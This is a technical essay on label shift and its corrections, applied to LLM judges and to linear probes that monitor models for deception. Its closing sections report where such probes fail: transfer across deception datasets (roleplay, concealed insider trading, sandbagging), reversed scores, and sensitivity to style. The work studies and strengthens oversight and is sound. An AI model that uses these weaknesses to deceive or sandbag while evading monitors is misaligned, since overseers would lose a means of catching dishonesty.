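Often the classes differ between the source and target only because of one or two recorded features. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the example of a disease in a population with equally many people above and below the age of 40. In the source, 40% of the older people and 20% of the younger ones have the disease. In the target, the rates are 50% and 10%. The prevalence is 30% in both, so a method that corrects only for a change in class proportions would make no correction.

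The sick as a whole don't match, because older people make up 83% of them in the target and 67% in the source. But older patients have the same symptoms as older patients did before, and likewise for younger ones. If z is the age group and x the symptoms,

q(x|y,z) = p(x|y,z)

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk call a change in p(y|z) under this condition "conditional probability shift". The correction is the label-shift formula with separate class weights for each group:

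q(y|x,z) ∝ p(y|x,z) · q(y|z)/p(y|z)

In the example, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5 for older people and by 0.44 for younger ones. A patient to whom the source classifier gives a 50% chance of disease should now get 60% if older and 31% if younger. If only the age distribution changes, no correction is needed, provided the classifier uses age as an input.

This also solves the problem of subclasses when the data record which subclass each example belongs to. For instance, a phone company that records whether an account belongs to a business can let the fraud rate change by different amounts for business and private accounts.

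With two age groups and no target labels, a team could run the EM algorithm separately in each group. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's method also handles features with many values, such as exact age. It models q(y|z) with a logistic regression and, in each round of EM, refits the regression to the corrected posteriors instead of averaging them.

On synthetic data and hospital records, the method had higher balanced accuracy (which gives every class equal weight) than existing methods, especially when the class proportions changed within groups but not overall.

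Finer groups make the assumption more plausible, but they leave less data for each estimate. If the target is split into ten equal groups and the disease is about equally common in all of them, the standard error of each group's estimated prevalence is about three times that of a single overall estimate. A regression reduces these standard errors by pooling data across groups, but its assumed shape may be wrong.

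The team may not know which features have shifted. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, assume only that few features have. Their assumption, which they call "sparse joint shift", allows the distribution of those features to change along with the class distribution. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, the share of customers who leave has risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before, and so do those who stay.

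The SEES method searches for weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. The weights can depend only on the class and a few features. SEES then uses the weighted source cases to predict the classifier's accuracy on the target. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in these predictions by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data identify the target distribution if the unshifted features still distinguish the classes well enough. The condition has to hold for every set of features that might have shifted, since we don't know which set did. It can't hold if more than half of the features might have shifted, because two candidate sets could then cover all the features, leaving none we could use to tell which set shifted.

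### Classes that match in a learned representation

Photographs of cats don't match drawings of cats pixel by pixel, but a neural network might extract features, such as the shape of the ears, that have the same distribution in both. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define "generalized label shift" as the condition that the classes match after some mapping r of the inputs. With z = r(x),

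q(z|y) = p(z|y) for every class y

All the results for label shift then apply to a classifier that uses only z.

The condition alone doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, because a mapping that sends every image to the same point satisfies it but destroys all the information. The mapping must also separate the classes.

Tasche notes that if z retains everything that helps to predict the class in both datasets, generalized label shift implies factorizable joint shift in the original inputs. The correction would then work on a classifier trained on those inputs, so he suggests that one might use the EM algorithm without searching for a representation. This is reasonable when the source contains inputs like those in the target. When the source consists of drawings and the target of photographs, the classifier has not learned reliable posteriors for photographs that the algorithm could correct,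 so a shared representation is worth looking for.

### Why forcing the marginals to match backfires

A team without target labels can't directly compare the classes in the two datasets. A popular alternative is to match the overall distributions of z. In a domain-adversarial neural network, a discriminator learns to distinguish source cases from target cases by their features, while the feature extractor learns to produce features that prevent this but remain useful for classifying the source.

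Matching the distribution of z across datasets causes errors whenever the class proportions differ. Suppose 50% of source cases and 10% of target cases are positive, and z has exactly the same distribution in both datasets. Any classifier that uses only z must then flag the same share of cases as positive in both.

In any population, the share flagged minus the share that is truly positive equals the false positives minus the false negatives, all as shares of the population. The total error is the sum of the false positives and false negatives, so it is at least as large as their difference. Therefore

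source error + target error ≥ |a − 0.5| + |a − 0.1| ≥ 0.4

The classifier's error rates on the source and target must add up to at least 40 percentage points, however much data the team has. If the classifier makes no errors on the source, it flags half of the target cases. At most 10% of target cases can be true positives, so at least 40% of target cases are false positives. A rule that never flags anyone would be wrong on only 10% of the target.

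The guaranteed error is smaller when the two distributions of z are only partly aligned. If they differ by a total variation distance of δ, the shares flagged can differ by at most δ, and the lower bound falls to 0.4 − δ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of classes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of total variation. In this example their bound is only 5 to 7 points, depending on the base of the logarithm, so the counting argument gives a much stronger bound.

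### Aligning with class weights

The solution is to weight each source case by its class weight before comparing the two distributions. In the example, positives get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and negatives get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted source then has 10% positives like the target, so matching the distributions no longer forces any errors.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights during training. After each pass through the data, they apply a version of BBSE that requires the weights to be non-negative and to imply class proportions that sum to one. They average the result with the previous weights and continue training.

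They applied this change to existing methods and created 100 tasks with different class proportions in the source and target. The estimated weights improved domain-adversarial networks by 6.55% on average, and the true weights, which a user wouldn't normally know, improved them by 8.14%. For a related method that also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions, the gains were 2.25% and 2.81%. The largest gains came when the class proportions differed most.

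Matching the weighted distributions is necessary for the classes to match, but it isn't sufficient. If cats and dogs are equally common in both datasets, a network could map photographs of cats to the features of drawn dogs, and photographs of dogs to those of drawn cats. The distributions would match, but the classifier would be wrong about every photograph. The researchers prove that weighted matching is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both datasets. A team can't check whether the regions are the same without target labels.

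Errors in the estimated weights can also persist through training. Training starts with all weights equal to 1, as if the class proportions hadn't changed. If the network aligned the features perfectly before the first update and made no errors on the source, the classifier would label half of the target cases positive. The estimated share of positives in the target would then be half, so the weights would stay at 1. The researchers prove that any wrong set of weights can persist in this way. Updating the weights early and often makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

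### What happened when both kinds of shift occurred together

Early benchmarks for domain adaptation had little or no difference in class proportions between source and target, so methods that fail when the proportions change could score well on them. *RLSbench* (2023) tests methods under "relaxed label shift", in which the class proportions may change arbitrarily and the inputs within each class also change in natural ways. It uses more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions, built from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. Each dataset includes data from several settings, so the inputs within each class differ between source and target. The changes in the target's class proportions range from mild to extreme.

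In a test of 13 popular methods, failures under changed class proportions were more widespread than earlier work had suggested. Some of the methods aligned the feature distributions of the source and target datasets, some trained a network on its own confident predictions for the target, and some adjusted an already trained network to the target inputs.

The researchers then added two steps that work with most of the methods:

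1. In each pass through the data, balance the classes in both datasets, using the network's predictions in place of the missing target labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions and correct the classifier for them.

The first step reduces the conflict described by the lower bound, because two balanced datasets have the same class proportions. It requires reasonably accurate predictions, since otherwise the target will still be unbalanced. The second step is the usual label-shift correction, which is needed because the classifier was trained on balanced data. Together, the two steps often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class proportions changed drastically, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. Adding them therefore seems to carry little risk for a team that doesn't know whether its class proportions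 have changed.

The size of these gains depends on the networks used at the time. In Chaudhari and colleagues' later experiment on indoor scenes, a larger pretrained network needed almost no adaptation, which suggests that adaptation may help less when the features are better.

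## Do the error rates of language-model judges and probes carry over to new data?

Researchers often measure the quality of a language model's answers by having another language model, the "judge", grade them. The judge is a classifier that takes a question and an answer and labels the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The true class is what a careful human would decide. The tested model's accuracy is the prevalence of correct answers, so estimating it with a judge is the same problem as estimating how many patients have pneumonia from the number a detector flags.

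### Correcting a judge's score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to judges. Humans label a calibration set of answers, which gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects). The estimator subtracts the judge's false positive rate from the share of answers it accepts, then divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

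Their main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so J is 0.6. This judge scores a model that is right half the time at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%. The raw score is correct only for a model with 75% accuracy. It also understates differences between models, since a 10-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only 6 points.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models were biased, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But each trial randomly split the same votes into calibration and test sets, so the judge's error rates could differ between them only by chance.

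A team could instead use the human labels to measure the model directly. Suppose the model is right half the time, and the judge in the example can grade as many answers as needed. With 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If humans graded 200 of the model's answers, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least about 85%. None of the seven judges they measured on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. With a weaker judge, this correction saves labels only if the team can reuse one calibration set for many batches of answers or many models, and the judge's error rates must then carry over to each of them.

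### When only the share of correct answers changes

A calibration set is expensive, so a team may keep using the same one as the answers being tested get better or worse. If the judge still accepts the same share of correct answers and the same share of incorrect ones, the correction stays valid. The correction uses only the error rates within each class, so the proportion of correct answers in the calibration set doesn't matter.

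Some rival methods use quantities that mix the two classes. Lee and colleagues simulated the judge above with a test set in which half of the answers are correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. With unlimited data, the formulas give these estimates of the test accuracy, which is really 50%:

| Method | Calibration set 25% correct | 50% correct | 75% correct |
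|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy in the calibration set | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Difference estimator | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The difference estimator, the basis of a popular method called prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the raw score. This judge's score is too high for a set with many incorrect answers and too low for one with many correct answers. When 75% of the calibration answers are correct, its mistakes cancel out, so the estimator subtracts nothing and the raw score stays at 60%.

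Conditional calibration uses the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of rejected answers that are correct. These are posteriors, so they change with the prior. In the last column, these shares are 90% and 30%. The judge accepts 60% of the test answers, so the estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed the advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction even though they advocate a different method. Their method fits a curve that converts the judge's graded score, not just its verdict, into the expected true quality. They used 9,999 pairs of answers with human preferences, kept the share of positive cases in the test set at its natural level of about 51%, and varied the share in the calibration set. The mean absolute bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Their own method's estimates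 were 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration cases were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were.

When both sets had the same class balance, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2. The graded score contains information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. But the fitted curve estimates a posterior, so it depends on the class proportions in the calibration set. In principle, maximum likelihood could use the graded scores and still allow for a change in these proportions.

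This experiment changed only the balance of the calibration set, so it confirms the mathematics of the correction. It doesn't test whether a judge has the same error rates on answers from different models.

### One judge and two models

The error rates will probably differ on new data. Judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality, so long and short answers can act as hidden subclasses. A judge could then accept a larger share of the incorrect answers from a model that writes longer answers. Mistakes by a stronger model may also be harder to spot.

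*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges' error rates separately on responses from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has an answer key to show which answers were correct. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, acted as judges. They saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter it chose, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

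Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration. In the shared version of the correction, the error rates came from Qwen's answers alone and were applied to both models, as a team might do when it has already labelled the answers of an older model. In the separate version, each model had its own error rates. The differences in accuracy below are Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points:

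| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw difference | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

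In biology, Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but with Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a team relying on this estimate would have been wrongly confident that Gemma 3 was less accurate.

The shared correction can't reverse a raw comparison that points the wrong way. When both models have the same assumed error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference, which leaves

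estimated difference = raw difference / J

The corrected difference here is −12.7/0.38, or about −33 points. J is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, so dividing by J always increases the magnitude of the difference.

Most of the discrepancy came from the judge's sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 40% and 35%. Gemma 4, as judge, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers. The judges may have rejected correct answers because Gemma 3 sometimes chose the right letter after poor or incomplete reasoning. Such an answer would match the answer key, but a judge that sees only the reasoning could reasonably reject it. Part of the apparent error would then come from different definitions of "correct".

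Fiedler also derives how far the estimate for one model moves if its error rates come from another. For a model with true accuracy θ, the shift is

[θ · (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) · (difference in specificity)] / J

where each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J is the borrowed value. Gemma 3's true accuracy in biology was 76.6%, so the formula gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)]/0.382, or −46 points. In the experiment, the shared correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, which is 52 points too low.

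### Using J and its difference as diagnostics

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and a confidence interval. A low J makes any corrected score less reliable, because dividing by J magnifies every error. Landesberg and Narayan found an average J of 0.05 for judging whether computer code was correct, which would turn a one-point error in the raw score into a 20-point error in the corrected score.

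A difference in J is a reason not to share a calibration set. For Mistral Large in biology, the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), which rules out equal error rates.

In mathematics, with the same judge, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, so equal values of J were plausible. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction estimated a difference in accuracy of −8.9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats an interval for the difference in J that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

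J can also hide a difference in error rates, because it adds sensitivity and specificity. In Fiedler's results for engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 64% for Gemma 3 and 80% for Qwen, while its sensitivity was 71% and 65%. These differences partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. But they reinforce each other in the formula for the shift. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

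### Why labels for each model help

If humans label some of each model's answers, the judge's error rates no longer have to match between models. Using these labels removed most of the error in mathematics with Gemma 4 as judge, moving the estimated difference from −5.7 to −0.8 points. In biology, the estimate was no longer confidently wrong, but it was too imprecise to be useful. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points because J for Gemma 3 was very close to zero.

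Even a moderate J can lead to a large error in the corrected accuracy. At the error rates measured on Qwen's own calibration answers, Mistral Large should have accepted 88% of Qwen's test answers in biology, but it accepted 82.6%. Dividing this gap of about 5 points by the J of 0.38 produced an error of 14 points, so the corrected accuracy was 57.7% instead of 71.8%. The gap is most likely due to chance, because the calibration and test questions came from a random split.

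With labels for each model, a team can also use a method that doesn't divide by J. PPI++ is a refinement of the difference estimator:

estimate = accuracy on the labelled answers + λ · (raw score on the test set − raw score on the labelled answers)

PPI++ chooses λ, the weight on the judge's labels, to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. In biology with Mistral Large, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true value.

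This is consistent with the finding that the difference estimator is biased when the share of correct answers changes. Fiedler's labelled answers came from the same model and the same pool of questions as the test answers, so the share could differ between the two sets only by chance. When the labels come from a different model, Fiedler shows that the estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimate, where the correction divides by J.

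A compromise is to let the error rates depend on something the team can observe. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and combining the results. The class-conditional distributions then need to match only within each group, as in Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's method. This helps if length explains why the judge treats two models differently, but not if the cause is something nobody has recorded.

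### Linear probes for deception

A judge reads what a model writes, while a linear probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe is usually a logistic regression on these numbers that predicts, for example, whether a response is honest or deceptive. Researchers hope to use probes to monitor models whose written output can't be trusted.

Probes can perform very well on data like those they were trained on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that probes on Llama 3.3 70B reached AUROCs above 0.96 on several kinds of deception. But a probe used for monitoring must also work on kinds of deception that its makers didn't anticipate.

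Tests in 2026 used three of Apollo's datasets, in which a model plays a deceptive character, conceals insider trading, or deliberately does badly on a test ("sandbagging"). Five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, processed responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. Each small model had one probe per dataset, trained on that dataset and tested on the other two, for a total of 30 transfers. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfers, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than random guessing.

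About 71% of the roleplaying responses were deceptive, compared with 53% for insider trading and 45% for sandbagging. These differences can't explain the result, because AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found similar failures in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used three datasets, each with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, covering false answers to factual questions, roleplay, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. When probes were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, every AUROC was at least 0.98. When they were tested on a different one, AUROCs ranged from 0.15 to 0.87 and averaged about 0.52 over the 24 transfers. Each probe reads the activations at one layer of the network. To check whether a poor choice of layer caused the failures,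 Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, but the average did not improve.

### What a fall in AUROC shows

If a fixed classifier's AUROC falls on new data by more than sampling error can explain, the distribution of its scores has changed within at least one class, and so has the distribution of inputs in that class. With some labelled target cases, AUROC is therefore a simple test of whether the class-conditional distributions match.

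The insider-trading dataset has 80 honest and 91 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a sampling standard error of about 0.044. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 would be about nine standard errors.

An unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the error rates carried over. If every score rises by the same amount in both classes, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed cut-off flags more honest cases, much as the phishing filters flagged more legitimate mail. A fall in AUROC does indicate that the scores changed in at least one class, but not which one. A probe could fail because deceptive responses look different, because honest ones do, or because the two datasets define deception differently.

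Probes trained on roleplaying did worse than chance on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 and standard errors below 0.02. They usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing their scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do this requires labels from the new dataset.

A reversed probe would also mislead anyone who used it to estimate how common deception is. Suppose a probe flags 85% of deceptive responses and 15% of honest ones in its own dataset, but 25% of deceptive responses and 75% of honest ones in a new dataset. If deception in the new data rises from 10% to 50%, the share of responses flagged falls from 70% to 50%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old error rates would fall from 79% to 50%, so deception would appear to have decreased when it had increased.

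One possible cause is that the roleplaying examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are answers to multiple-choice questions. Even the smallest model's probe was almost perfect within the sandbagging dataset, which suggests that the probes may have relied on some superficial feature of those answers rather than on deception.

### Training on more varied styles

If probes learn superficial features, more varied training data should help. Kumar first took probes trained on plainly worded answers to factual questions and tested them on answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. The average AUROC was 0.76 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.49 for the one with 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the features the probe relies on.

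Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. Kumar concludes that the earlier failures came from narrow training data, not from a limit on what the activations contain.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the added styles. In the second experiment, probes without the extra training data already averaged 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. The extra data therefore raised the averages on those styles by about six points. Kumar attributes the higher baseline for the larger model to a different choice of layer.

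Training on varied data probably helps by making the probe rely on features that satisfy generalized label shift across styles. But it helps only with the kinds of variation in the training data, and Kumar varied the style while keeping the same kind of deception. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on more styles would fix the failures to transfer between roleplay, false answers and contradicted beliefs.

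These probes may detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Kumar's models were instructed to answer either honestly or falsely, but in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" factual examples the model may have given the correct answer. The probes detected both these examples and the actual lies with AUROCs of at least 0.998. If the probes do detect the instruction, the answers of a model that deceives without being told to might belong to a class absent from the probes' training data.

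### Matching probes to types of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception instead of looking for one that works everywhere. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trained each probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They could target types such as concealment, exaggeration or lying under pressure by rewording the instructions.

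The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

On ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses, the mean AUROCs were:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
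| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

The gain from matching the probe to the type of dishonesty varied widely. On a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and a probe aimed at dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. Where models lied on explicit instructions, the standard probe already had 0.984, and matching added almost nothing.

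The average of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing how the probes scored on it. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a probe is, and a team monitoring a new system would have to choose one in advance. Natarajan and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known beforehand. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes that target those kinds.

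Probes trained on part of each dataset did much better still, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes almost perfectly, at least within a dataset, though these probes may also have used superficial features. If a team can label examples from the setting it wants to monitor, training a new probe on them is likely to help more than searching for an old probe that transfers.
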